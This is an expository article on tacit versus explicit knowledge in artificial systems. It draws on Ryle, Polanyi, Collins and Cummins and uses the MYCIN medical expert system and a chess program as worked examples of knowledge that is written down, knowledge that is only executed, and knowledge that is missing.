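# Where knowledge resides in artificial systems, and how tacit knowledge differs from inspectable representation

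## What it means for a machine to hold knowledge

An artificial system holds knowledge when something inside it, either built in or learned in training, corresponds to the things it deals with and guides what it does. Some of this knowledge takes the form of statements that the system stores and consults. Some lies in the order of a program's steps, the numbers that make up a neural network, the physical properties of a chip, or the relations among machines and people who do a job together. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about the underlying distinction between what a person can state and what a person can only do. Where a machine's knowledge resides matters in practice to engineers and regulators, because anyone who wants to check or correct the machine must first find the knowledge that guides it.

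Suppose two programmers each write a program that adds 20 per cent sales tax at a shop's till. The first puts the rate on a line of a file, which the program reads at every sale and overwrites when head office sends a new rate. The second doesn't write the rate anywhere, but has the program divide a price by five and add the result at forty places in the code. Customers pay the same in both shops. When the government changes the tax, however, someone has to search the second program for every division by five that calculates tax, and leave alone those that serve another purpose.

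The first program contains an explicit representation of the rate. An explicit representation is an item, stored or built while the system runs, that has the relevant content and that the system can use as a premise and revise. The second program has only tacit knowledge of the rate, meaning knowledge that guides behaviour without being explicitly represented. This tacit knowledge is also procedural, meaning that the program can carry out a process but contains no statement about that process.

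### Knowing how and knowing that

In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle accused other philosophers of neglecting a distinction everyone else makes between knowing that something is the case, such as that Ithaca is in New York State, and knowing how to do something, such as cook, swim or argue. He opposed those he called intellectualists, who hold that an action is intelligent only because a separate act of thinking about rules or facts accompanies and guides it.

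Ryle's first counterexample is a chess player. A strong player passes on every rule and tactical maxim he can think of to a weak one, who memorises them all and can recite them on demand. The weak player may still play stupidly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position, or sees it and cannot apply it. The intellectualist will want to add a further piece of knowledge about when to apply the maxims, and this is where the regress begins:

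1. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if the agent first considers some proposition about how to do it, and considers it intelligently.
2. Considering a proposition is itself something people do well or badly. A player can call the wrong maxim to mind.
3. By the supposition, considering the first proposition intelligently requires the agent to consider a second, about how to do the considering.
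4. The second requires a third, and so on without end.
5. No intelligent act could then ever begin. People do act intelligently, so the supposition is false.

Ryle used a puzzle of Lewis Carroll's to show that knowing how to reason differs from knowing facts. A pupil understands the premises of an argument and its conclusion but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds another premise, that if the original premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too but still does not see that the conclusion follows, and adding more premises will never help. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference means being able to move from some facts to others, and that no additional fact can replace that ability.

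This regress applies to computers too, since a processor that had to look up how to carry out each instruction would never carry one out. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, reports that even Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, the strongest defenders of thought as computation over explicit symbols, accept that a system's rules must at some level give way to hardwired processes. A system can therefore execute a rule, in the sense of behaving as a program's instruction dictates, without representing that instruction. The philosopher Robert Cummins later applied this distinction between executing and representing a rule to chess programs. The regress does not settle whether such unrepresented knowledge is only a thin layer of circuitry beneath a large store of explicit statements or nearly everything a machine knows.

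Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived intellectualism in 2001 by arguing that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. They answer the regress by denying that every use of knowledge needs a prior act of contemplation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* covers this reply and its predecessors. Carl Ginet had already pointed out that a person leaving a room turns the knob automatically, using the knowledge that turning it opens the door without having to think about it. Stanley and Williamson also deny that every performance draws on know-how. A clumsy person who trips does not thereby show the knowledge of how to tumble that a clown shows by tumbling on purpose. If calling a fact to mind is more like tripping than like the clown's tumble, it needs no know-how of its own, and the regress stops after one step.

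Stanley and Williamson's positive case rests largely on grammar. Someone who knows where to find an Italian newspaper knows a proposition that answers the question "where?". By analogy, they argue, someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows, of some way of riding, that he or she could ride in that way. But a non-swimmer can watch a swimmer, hear from the instructor "that is a way in which you could swim too", believe it, and still not know how to swim. Stanley and Williamson answer that the learner must grasp the way of swimming under a "practical mode of presentation", and critics have complained that this phrase presupposes the know-how it is meant to explain. The grammar also differs between languages. Russian has a separate verb for knowing how, which takes neither a question nor a "that" clause. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, denies that Stanley and Williamson give any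 reason to take their proposal seriously.

The most useful revision of intellectualism here comes from the philosopher Carlotta Pavese, who models practical modes of presentation on computer programs. A program breaks a task down into operations that the system can already perform, so a system that represents a task this way can do it. This preserves intellectualism, but it makes the representation depend on abilities that the system has without representing them, which is close to Ryle's view. Whether the system can consult the steps as a text or just carries them out depends on the particular machine.

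Behaving in accordance with a rule is not enough to show that a machine tacitly knows the rule, because many different mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. Ryle made a complaint about human reasoning that applies here too. He attacked as a "shuffle" the suggestion that an untaught reasoner knows the logician's formulas "implicitly", because those who make it insist that the reasoner knows a proposition while conceding that nobody ever finds the reasoner acknowledging it. To meet this difficulty, the philosopher Martin Davies defined tacit knowledge more strictly, requiring a single inner cause behind a whole pattern of behaviour.

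### What people know and cannot tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to the philosophy of science, studied knowledge from the perspective of the person who has the skill. *The Tacit Dimension* (Polanyi, 1966) starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". People immediately recognize a familiar face in a crowd, for example, but cannot say which features they recognized it by. In a paper on the structure of such knowledge, Polanyi explained that this happens because a person who attends to a whole relies on its particulars without attending to them. Turning full attention to a particular destroys the meaning it had as part of the whole, as when a reader starts to study the shapes of the letters and loses track of what the sentence means.

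*Tacit knowledge* (2020), an essay on a philosophy blog, points out that Polanyi's formula, "we can know more than we can tell," defines tacit knowledge only by what it is not. The definition therefore depends on what counts as telling, which is hard to settle for machines. We can print every number in a face-recognition network, which we cannot do for a brain, but someone reading the printout will still not know which features of the face mattered.

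In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist of science Harry Collins classified tacit knowledge by what prevents people from making it explicit. Relational tacit knowledge goes unstated for social reasons: specialists keep secrets, or do not realise what a newcomer lacks. In the 1970s Collins had studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser, and found none that had succeeded using published papers alone. They needed contact with people who already had a working laser. Such knowledge can be written down, so a machine can have it once someone records it, and a machine that learns from examples may pick it up even if no one does.

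Somatic tacit knowledge stays tacit because of the limits of the human body and brain. Polanyi worked out that cyclists keep their balance by steering, for a given angle of lean, along a path whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Riders do not calculate this, and a learner could not apply it in the half-second before falling over. Machines do not have this limit. Engineers have built robots that ride bicycles, and a control program can contain the formula that human riders follow without knowing it, so the machine's knowledge may be more explicit than the person's.

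Collective tacit knowledge is the hard case for machines. A cyclist in traffic also has to know when a driver's glance means "go ahead", which varies by city and decade. Collins argued that such knowledge resides in the society itself, that individuals draw on it by living there, and that nobody knew how to bring up a machine that way. Language models have since weakened this argument. They learn from enormous amounts of text that people wrote to one another, and they follow conventions of tone and tact that nobody spelled out as rules. Collins's argument still holds for changes in custom, since a model with fixed weights can follow them only through new text it is given.

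### Explicit for whom?

A sentence on a page seems to be the model case of explicit representation. Its words have a location, have a definite meaning, keep that meaning when moved to another page, and are immediately available to anyone who reads the language. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh listed these four features in 1990 and warned against expecting to find them all inside a mind. He argued that availability matters most, in a passage that Steiner quotes: "Explicitness really concerns how quickly information can be accessed". On this proposal, information is explicit when the system can access it in a short, fixed amount of processing, however large the item that contains it.

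On Kirsh's account, explicitness is a matter of degree and depends on the reader as well as the notation. In decimal notation, 8,633 is visibly odd because its last digit is 3, and a thousand-digit numeral would be no harder to judge. The numeral also determines the prime factors, 89 and 97, but a person who tries the primes in order needs 24 divisions to find them. Writing the number as 89 × 97 shows the factors, but the reader then has to multiply to get the decimal digits. In base three the number is 102211202, and the last digit no longer settles whether it is odd. The reader has to add all nine digits and see that the sum, 11, is odd, and a longer numeral would need a longer sum. These notations all carry the same information, but they differ in what a reader with given skills can quickly take from them.

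Steiner thinks this conflates how a content is present with how easily the system can access it. An early stage of a visual system may carry a definite signal that only the next stage can use, and that signal hardly seems less present because the rest of the system can't use it. A fact that someone could recall in a moment also differs from one that is active in thought now, though both are easy to access. Steiner's alternative requires a distinct structure whose occurrence has the function of carrying that one content.

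The definition of explicit representation given with the shop tills takes one condition from each side. An item must exist, and the system must be able to do something with it. Ryle gives a reason for the second condition. Someone may recite a list of road distances, including the one from Oxford to Henley, yet be unable to say how far Nettlebed is from Oxford when told how far it is from Henley. Ryle called this museum-possession of knowledge, as opposed to workshop-possession.

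If explicitness depends on a reader, the same information can be explicit to any combination of the system itself, its maker, and outsiders such as auditors or patients. A programmer's comment in the source code, such as "rate as of April", is plain to the maker and to any outsider with access to the file, but the computer discards it before the program runs. In a finished commercial program, the processor uses every instruction and the maker can read the source code, but the customer receives only machine code. Inside a neural network, one part may use a signal that nobody, including the maker, can interpret.

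An inspectable representation is one that an outside person can read without first reconstructing its content by experiment. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses "explicit" in a similar sense, for knowledge in a medium separate from the system that produced it, where others can read, cite and revise it directly. It calls knowledge implicit if it exists only in a model's internal numbers. This distinction suits the paper's purpose of designing records that one AI system can pass to the next, but it is too coarse for finding out how a given machine works, because an item can be explicit for the system even if no person can read it, and the system may not use an item that people can read.

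### Inside a neural network

A neural network is a large arithmetical procedure made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the total through a simple function, often one that turns negative totals into zero. The unit's output is called its activation. People usually count the constants as weights too. The network keeps its weights after training but computes new activations for each input.

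A unit with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, computes "and" if both weights are 1 and the constant is −1. Its output is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, although no part of it is a statement about "and". If the constant is 0 instead, the unit responds when either input is 1. In a real network, training sets the weights, rather than a person choosing them by hand. It starts from random values and gradually adjusts them all in whatever direction reduces the error on examples. The makers therefore know the procedure that produced the weights, but usually do not know what any one weight contributes.

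Real networks also rarely reserve a unit for a single content. Suppose that, among four units, activity in the first and second stands for "cat" and activity in the second and third for "dog". The second unit is active for both, so its activity alone doesn't determine which animal is represented. In a distributed representation like this, a pattern over many units carries the content, and each unit takes part in many contents. Storage in the weights is even more distributed, because the same set of weights holds everything the network has learned. The philosopher Andy Clark calls such storage explicit because the network can easily unfold the knowledge for use, but Steiner disagrees because no distinct structure carries any one of the contents. By the definition used for the tills, knowledge in the weights alone is ordinarily tacit, but it can give rise to an explicit representation if the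 running network builds a pattern of activations with that content and then uses it.

Language models are networks that predict the next piece of a text, and nearly all use a design called the transformer. The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets each token's list draw information from the lists of earlier tokens, and a second step transforms each list separately. Both steps add their results to the existing list, so each list gathers information as it passes through the layers. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's list to compute a probability for each possible next token. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, had 96 layers and 175 billion weights.

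One of the two main ways researchers look for a piece of information in a network is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads the information from the network's activations. A probe might read whether the subject of a sentence is singular, for example. Researchers keep the probe small because a more powerful one could work out an answer that isn't explicit in the activations, much as a program can compute a number's prime factors from its digits. Even a good probe shows only that the information is available, and the network may not use it.

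To find out whether an internal part of a system affects its behaviour, researchers need to intervene by changing that part and seeing which behaviour changes. They might run a language model on "The key on the table" and again on "The keys on the table", copy the activations at one layer from the first run into the second, and see whether the model now favours "is" over "are". If it does, those activations affect the model's choice of verb. The results can be misleading, because an artificial change can push the network into a state that it never enters on its own. A lack of change in behaviour doesn't show that the part is irrelevant either, because another part may have compensated.

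### Four questions to ask of a machine

Claims that a machine "knows" something usually bundle several claims together, and four questions pull them apart.

1. Is there an item in the system with this content? The first till has a line that gives the tax rate. In the second, forty divisions add up to the same policy, and none of them is about tax in general.

2. Who can read it: the system, its maker, an outsider? For a person who must challenge a machine's decision, a representation that only the machine can use is little better than none.

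3. Does it cause the behaviour? A file may state a rate that the program never consults, and a network may carry information that plays no part in its answer. Reading an item, however easily, does not settle this; an intervention can.

4. Can someone change it alone? The owner of the first till corrects one line and every later sale comes out right. Where one set of weights serves many contents, a correction to one may disturb others, and Gao and colleagues count this difficulty of updating without side effects among the main drawbacks of knowledge that exists only in a model's parameters.

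## MYCIN: medical rules that left out the reasons for them

MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on which organisms were probably causing a patient's infection and which drugs to give. Researchers at Stanford University built it in the 1970s with specialists in infectious disease. By 1979 it held about 450 rules of the form "if these things are true of the patient, then this conclusion follows", and a doctor could read any of them in something close to English. Like the tax rate in the first shop's file, each rule was a separate item that the program consulted as it ran and that someone could edit. The rules were a very clear case of explicit representation. Yet when William Clancey, a member of the team, tried to use them to teach medical students, he found that they left out much of what the team had relied on to write them.

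### How the rules chain backwards

*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) gives a short rule as an example. If a bacterium is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence that it is *Neisseria*. The rule gives this conclusion a strength, called a certainty factor, of 0.8. MYCIN stored the rule as a list of symbols in the programming language LISP, using a library of 60 basic functions. Each function had an English template with blanks, which the program could fill in to translate any rule it reasoned with into text for the doctor.

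MYCIN worked backwards from what it needed to find out:

1. It takes a goal, such as finding which organisms are causing the meningitis.
2. It collects every rule whose conclusion bears on that goal.
3. It tries these rules one after another, checking the clauses of each in order. If it does not yet know whether a clause is true, finding out becomes a new goal, and it returns to step 2.
4. If no rule settles a goal, it asks the doctor.
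5. When all the clauses of a rule hold, it records the conclusion with its certainty and goes on to the remaining rules, which may add evidence for or against.

As it worked, the program recorded its goals in a tree, with a rule linking each goal to the one above it. A doctor who did not see the point of a question could type WHY. MYCIN then moved one step up the tree and printed the rule it found there.

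*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) reproduces a consultation in which question 23 asks whether a patient named J. Smith is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor types WHY, and MYCIN cites Rule 343, by which a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed. The doctor types WHY again and gets Rule 395, by which a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids. A third WHY brings up Rule 543. MYCIN has already established that the infection is bacterial meningitis and that the evidence is only circumstantial. If J. Smith is also receiving corticosteroids, the rule gives evidence for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

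The doctor then answers no to question 23. MYCIN concludes from Rule 343 that J. Smith is not immunosuppressed and from Rule 395 that J. Smith has had no steroids, so Rule 543 fails at its fourth clause. MYCIN doesn't need to prompt the doctor about steroids. If the doctor later asks whether MYCIN considered steroids, the program can cite Rule 395 and question 23.

These answers are accurate, but they don't explain the medicine. Steroids matter because they weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection. Rule 395 depends on this fact but runs from the absence of the effect to the absence of the cause, because that saves a question. MYCIN could interpret WHY only as a request for the rule that needed the information and the goal that rule served, and it could not explain why the rule was true.

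The explanation program also had no access to the code that chained the rules together. MYCIN used this code to work backwards, but it had no representation of the method. Scott and colleagues therefore wrote what they knew about the code into separate routines, each of which answered one type of question.

### A blind test against physicians

MYCIN prescribed well even though its rules left out the reasons for them. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports a test on ten difficult cases of meningitis, which a physician unacquainted with the program's methods chose from hospital records. MYCIN, seven Stanford physicians and a medical student each recommended treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment the patients had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, without knowing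 who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment (out of 10) | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 each (mean 55.5%) | 3 to 5 each | 0 or 1 each |
| Fellow in infectious diseases | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
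| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but only two ratings ahead of the best specialist, so the ten cases are better evidence that it matched the specialists than that it surpassed them. The experts also disagreed with one another. In one of the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, half the judges had themselves chosen the drug it prescribed. The judges saw only prescriptions, so the test did not assess MYCIN's explanations.

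### What students could not learn from the rules

If MYCIN's rules performed as well as a specialist, they seemed likely to be good teaching material. *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* (Clancey, 1979) describes GUIDON, a program that gave a student a patient case to diagnose and compared the student's questions and conclusions with MYCIN's. Clancey concluded that the rules were a good basis for a tutor but not enough alone.

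Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, recalls an exchange that showed him why. A student suggested that *Neisseria* might be causing a 34-year-old's meningitis, and gave the patient's age as the reason. GUIDON replied that age was not evidence for *Neisseria*. The student's idea was reasonable, and MYCIN had a rule linking ages 15 to 55 with the organism. GUIDON rejected the idea because MYCIN had not yet established the rule's other clauses, and nothing in the rule marked age as the evidence and the other clauses as conditions for using it.

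The clauses of Rule 535 serve different purposes. The rule applies if the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17 and the patient is an alcoholic. It then gives evidence for *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2). Only the last clause is medical evidence for these organisms. Alcoholics tend to breathe in secretions from the mouth and throat, which carries bacteria to the lungs, and they have weaker defences. The rule's writers added the age clause because they assumed that children are not alcoholics and did not want the program to ask whether a child was one. They did not record that assumption as a fact about society.

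The order of clauses joined by "and" makes no difference in logic, but MYCIN checked them from left to right, so a rule that put alcoholism before age could lead it to ask whether a four-year-old was an alcoholic. The builders later added a preview step that discarded a rule if any clause was already known to be false, which would prevent this question whenever the patient's age was on record. MYCIN still had no statement connecting age with alcoholism.

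The first and third clauses contain a diagnostic strategy. Because "meningitis" comes before "bacterial", and both come before the particular organism, MYCIN first determines whether there is an infection, then whether it is meningitis, whether it is bacterial, and finally which bacteria are the cause. The rule's writers chose this sensible way to narrow down a diagnosis, but they recorded it only in the order of the clauses, so MYCIN cannot explain why it asks about meningitis first.

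The order of the rules themselves had no such rationale. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had typed them in, so a student would find no method in the sequence of its questions. In one consultation it asked about neurosurgery, crowded living conditions, alcoholism, infection in hospital, epiglottitis, ear infection, removal of the spleen and burns, in this order. Alcoholism and removal of the spleen both bear on *Diplococcus*, but three other questions separate them.

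Other omissions are more basic. The rules mention *E. coli* many times, but Clancey found no statement in MYCIN that *E. coli* is a bacterium. The rule language could link two items but had no way to label the link as "is a kind of", "is part of" or "causes". The certainty factors also have no single meaning. In the rules based on causes, they generally combine how likely an organism is with how important it is to consider when choosing treatment, and a reader can't tell from a figure such as 0.4 how much each contributed.

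The rule that first puzzled Clancey prohibited tetracycline for patients under eight (seven in some of his accounts), because the drug binds to growing bones and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth. A doctor who knows this also knows when to break the rule, since discoloured teeth are acceptable if tetracycline is the only drug that will save a child's life. MYCIN contained the rule but not the reason for it, so it had no basis for making an exception.

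The builders did give rules extra fields for the author's name, references to the medical literature and, for some complicated rules, a justification in ordinary prose, according to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*. As with a programmer's comment, people can inspect such a note, but the program cannot reason from it.

### Four levels, and a program that stated two more of them

Clancey sorted the knowledge a teacher would need into four levels. The table applies them to the steroid rule from J. Smith's consultation and to the tetracycline rule.

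| Level | Steroid rule | Tetracycline rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy: when to think of the rule | Look for factors that widen the range of possible causes | Check for reasons against a drug when choosing treatment |
| Structure: how its terms fit into wider categories | Taking steroids is one way to become a compromised host; the organisms are unusual causes of bacterial meningitis | Age is one of several patient factors, as pregnancy is |
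| Inference rule: the link itself | Steroids suggest *E. coli* and similar bacteria | Under eight, no tetracycline |
| Support: why the link holds | Steroids impair the immune response to bacteria normally found in the body | The drug discolours growing teeth |

MYCIN stated the inference rules. It carried out parts of the strategy and relied on parts of the structure, so its knowledge of these was tacit. The support was mostly missing, because a program can follow the tetracycline rule perfectly without any information about tooth chemistry. "Implicit in the rules" can therefore describe either tacit or missing knowledge. An investigator could recover the top-down strategy by studying how MYCIN behaves, but could not learn what tetracycline does to teeth from any study of MYCIN.

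Clancey and Letsinger (1981), in *NEOMYCIN*, describe a reconstruction of MYCIN that states much of the strategy and structure separately. NEOMYCIN contains a taxonomy of diseases, in which bacterial meningitis, for instance, is a kind of acute meningitis. Separate screening rules hold facts such as the relation between age and alcoholism. The strategy consists of meta-rules, which govern how the medical rules are used and mention no particular disease. Under one meta-rule, if two diseases under consideration differ in some feature, the program should ask a question that distinguishes them.

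In a sample case, a four-year-old called Mike has double vision, a headache and a stiff neck. NEOMYCIN is considering chronic meningitis and a brain abscess, both long-lasting infections of the central nervous system. Only the abscess is confined to one place, so the meta-rule leads NEOMYCIN to ask whether Mike has signs that point to one area of the brain. MYCIN would have asked such a question only because a clause in some rule called for it. NEOMYCIN can give the question's purpose because that purpose is written into the program and led it to ask.

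The rebuilding took many hours of discussion with the people who first wrote the rules. In early trials NEOMYCIN reached results comparable to MYCIN's with fewer questions, though Clancey and Letsinger report no blind test like the earlier one. NEOMYCIN did not reason from the support for its rules, so it had no better grounds than MYCIN for breaking one. Some strategy also remained tacit in the meta-rules. Their order makes the program consider a disease's neighbours in the taxonomy before its subtypes, but no rule states this preference. Under Ryle's regress, designers can choose where the unstated procedure begins but cannot eliminate it.

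### Getting doctors to say what they know

The way MYCIN's builders questioned doctors may explain why the doctors did not supply Clancey's missing levels. The builders recall in *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* that it was "totally useless" to ask experts to tell them everything they knew. They made progress by discussing particular difficult patients with the doctors and pressing them to justify each question or decision. This drew out single facts, and the team turned each into a rule.

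*Knowledge Engineering*, another account from the project, describes the routine that followed. The expert proposed a rule, a programmer entered it, the team reran old cases to see whether the advice had got worse, and the expert tried new cases until something went wrong. Bennett and Engelmore, in *Experience Using EMYCIN*, call the slowness of such work a crucial bottleneck for the field. The team had hoped that experts could write each rule without looking at the others. A single rule was easy to edit, but some experts could not decide how strong a piece of evidence was until they compared the rule with similar ones, and sometimes they also needed to know how the program would use it.

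When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, they very often could not, or did so slowly and tentatively. They may have once learned the reasons and no longer needed them, since the chemistry of tetracycline is the same for every child. Clancey thought that in some cases they might never have learned them. In those cases, no interview technique will uncover the reason, because the doctor never knew it and it has to be looked up in a pharmacology journal.

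Even when experts can readily explain a rule, their explanation may be wrong. It may be a memory aid rather than the basis of the rule. For example, medical students long learned that bacteria "eat glucose", which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Research has discredited this explanation, but low glucose is still a useful sign.

Strategy was easier to obtain from the right person. Tim Beckett, a physician known at Stanford as a good teacher, told students to ask general questions before "zeroing in" and not to leave out important possibilities at the top. Clancey and Letsinger built NEOMYCIN's strategy largely from recordings of such advice. In Collins's terms, this knowledge was tacit only for relational reasons, because MYCIN's developers had seen no need to record it. These are the builders' own accounts of one project, but they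 show that "experts can't say what they know" conflates knowledge that nobody asked for with knowledge that the expert does not have. Researchers have since tried to put into words skills that machines acquired without a human teacher.

### Whose knowledge was it?

As a newcomer to the project, Clancey labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System"* (1993), he writes that a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know". He had come to think that knowledge is not a set of things someone can possess. He also thought that a medical student needs to learn how to take part in a community of practitioners, which includes learning who devised a classification of diseases and when it misleads.

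MYCIN represented "alcoholic" only as a yes-or-no question whose answer was used in certain rules. The doctor supplied the rest of the word's meaning. Clancey also gives an example of a problem that MYCIN's rules could not diagnose because circumstances had changed. A fungal meningitis that people normally caught in California's San Joaquin Valley once appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area, because unusual winds had carried the organism there. A specialist who knows how the disease spreads can work out that a patient need not have visited the valley.

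MYCIN still had knowledge of its own, though with much less content than a doctor would find in the same printout. Its rules did more than describe what doctors think, because the program used them to conclude that J. Smith had not received steroids, a fact nobody had entered. The team intervened on the rules whenever it changed one and reran its library of old cases, and the differences in the advice showed that the rules caused the program's behaviour. The missing reasons don't show that MYCIN lacked knowledge, since physicians who could not justify a rule still knew it. The rules also drew on more than what three doctors knew. The team used journals and hundreds of hospital records as well, and Clancey himself says that the team was taking part in medical science when it worked out new concepts and causal models.

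Clancey also came to doubt his distinction between implicit and explicit knowledge. He asks how, if MYCIN doesn't understand alcoholism, a separate rule that children are probably not alcoholics is any more explicit than an age clause placed before the alcoholism clause. As with the two shop tills, the separate rule is more explicit because the program can use it wherever alcoholism comes up and someone can correct it in one place, whereas the age clauses are scattered through the rules like the divisions by five.

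## A chess program that brought its queen out early

MYCIN's rules referred explicitly to age and alcoholism, but in the 1970s the philosopher Daniel Dennett described a chess program that followed a policy that was not written in any of its parts. The designer of a rival program had complained to him that "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The queen is the strongest piece, and a player who brings it out too soon may spend many moves rescuing it from weaker ones. The remark was useful because opponents could usually count on chasing the program's queen around the board. Dennett noted that the program represented a great deal explicitly, but that nothing in it meant "I should get my queen out early".

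Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, asks where such a policy could be if nothing in the system states it. He first sets aside the uninteresting possibility that the program contains a rule for adopting, in certain circumstances, the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece. If those circumstances come up in most openings, the running program will regularly build the goal "deploy the queen". That goal is an explicit representation even if the programmer never typed the word "queen", so reading the source code is not enough to find out what a system represents. Cummins assumes that Dennett's program never builds such a goal, and looks for other explanations.

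### Information in the order of the steps

Cummins imagines a program that finds faults in electrical circuits. It tests the power supply first and checks the capacitors (components that store charge) only if the supply works. When the program reaches the capacitor check, it therefore has the information that the power supply works, though nothing in its memory has to record this. The programmer can rely on that information when writing every later step. Cummins calls such information control-implicit, after "flow of control", the programmers' term for the order in which a program carries out its instructions. MYCIN's diagnostic strategy was likewise implicit in the order of its clauses.

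A chess program could pick up the habit of early queen moves like this, as Cummins shows with a deliberately crude design:

1. The program considers its pieces from the least valuable to the most valuable. It turns to the queen only if no lesser piece has an acceptable move, which the programmer expects will keep the queen at home.
2. The programmer wrote the routine that scores moves with the middle and end of the game in mind, so it favours aggressive moves.
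3. Early in the game, lesser pieces have few aggressive moves, so few of their moves score well enough.
4. The program therefore turns to the queen much sooner than the programmer intended.

The precaution meant to hold the queen back now causes the program to bring it out early. By the time the program considers queen moves, it is in effect treating all other moves as too timid. It has no goal about the queen, so a programmer who searched the code for the cause would find nothing that favours early queen moves.

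### Information in the surroundings

Directions can lead to a house without stating where it is. Cummins gives the example of "Two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon". A reader cannot work out the location by reasoning from these words and the starting address, but has to follow the directions on the ground or on a detailed map. If Cummins wrote one set of directions to his own house and another to his friend Paul's, a reader could not tell from the two texts whether the men lived in the same place. Yet the directions carry information about where the house is, since someone who follows them and arrives at the bus depot can fairly complain that they were wrong.

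This information is domain-implicit, meaning it lies partly in the surroundings. It can also become false even if the directions don't change. The station wagon is a good landmark as long as its owner is home from work and has parked in the usual place. On another evening, the same directions may lead to the deli.

Suppose a chess program has a set of fairly weak tactics for gaining early control of the centre of the board. Strong opponents tend to answer them in similar ways, until the program can protect its knights only by bringing out the queen. This happens in game after game, although the tactics have nothing to do with the queen. Cummins remarks that early queen deployment is then really the opponent's goal. It is still a flaw in the program, but finding it requires working out how good players would reply as well as reading the program, just as finding the wrong turning in the directions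 requires knowing the streets.

### Executing a rule without representing it

The program might instead contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Even with this explicit instruction, Cummins denies that the program thinks it should bring the queen out, because it merely executes a rule that the programmer believed.

Cummins contrasts this instruction with another, to update the program's record of the position after each of the opponent's moves. Executing the update instruction creates a representation of where the pieces stand, which the program can use as a premise in deciding what to do and can correct as the game goes on. Executing the queen instruction creates no representation of the rule, so the program cannot reason from the rule or count lost games as evidence against it. He compares the program to a rubber band, which stretches when pulled but does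 not represent a rule about stretching.

The rule is in the program file on the computer's disk, but Cummins argues that the file is a representation for a system other than the chess player. A chess program often runs with the help of an interpreter, another program that reads the instructions in the file and carries them out. The interpreter uses the line about the queen as data, and would do something else if the line were different. The chess player is the system that tracks the position and chooses moves, and it never reads the file. An engineer could also build the same player directly in circuitry, with no file or interpreter. It would make the same moves and keep the same record of the position, so the file cannot be part of what the player represents about chess.

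### Procedures or statements?

Cummins also compares how an expert and a novice deal with an appliance that won't start. The expert follows a rule to check whether it is plugged in. The novice has only the belief that an unplugged appliance won't start, and has to work out from this that the plug is worth checking. The expert is faster, and the two will make different kinds of mistake. Cummins concludes that they know different things, because the expert knows what to do and the novice has to figure it out. But someone with the novice's belief can also work out how to stop a heater whose switch has jammed, which the expert's rule does not cover.

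In the 1970s AI researchers argued over which of these forms a machine's knowledge should take. Terry Winograd took the procedural side in the title of *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, which describes SHRDLU, a program that obeyed typed English instructions to move toy blocks and answered questions about what it had done. Goldstein and Papert, in *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, held that intelligence rests on using large amounts of varied knowledge "in procedural ways" rather than on a few general principles. Researchers on the declarative side wanted programs to store facts as statements and draw conclusions from them by general methods. One statement could then serve many purposes, and someone could add another without rewriting the program. The proceduralists replied that a store of facts does not determine when to use each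 fact.

An older program shows why each side needed the other. *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Winograd, 1974) describes SIR, which Bertram Raphael wrote at MIT in the 1960s. A user could type in that a nostril is part of a nose, a nose is part of a person, a professor is a teacher and a teacher is a person. SIR could then answer "yes" when asked whether a nostril is part of a professor. It stored the facts as separate items but had no very general way of combining "is part of" with "is a kind of", so special parts of the program had to handle questions that involved more than one relation. The conclusions SIR could draw from its stored facts therefore depended on its procedures.

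Minsky (1974), in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, called for larger units of knowledge whose factual and procedural contents were "more intimately connected". By 1980 the standard definition included both. Barr and Davidson (1980), in the AI handbook chapter *Representation of Knowledge*, define a representation as data structures together with the procedures that interpret them. They write that a data structure alone is no more knowledge than an encyclopedia is without a reader. Cummins recalls that everyone had decided to use whichever form suited the programming task, and that the controversy "died for want of an issue". He adds that Drew McDermott, in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), told the field never to talk about it again.

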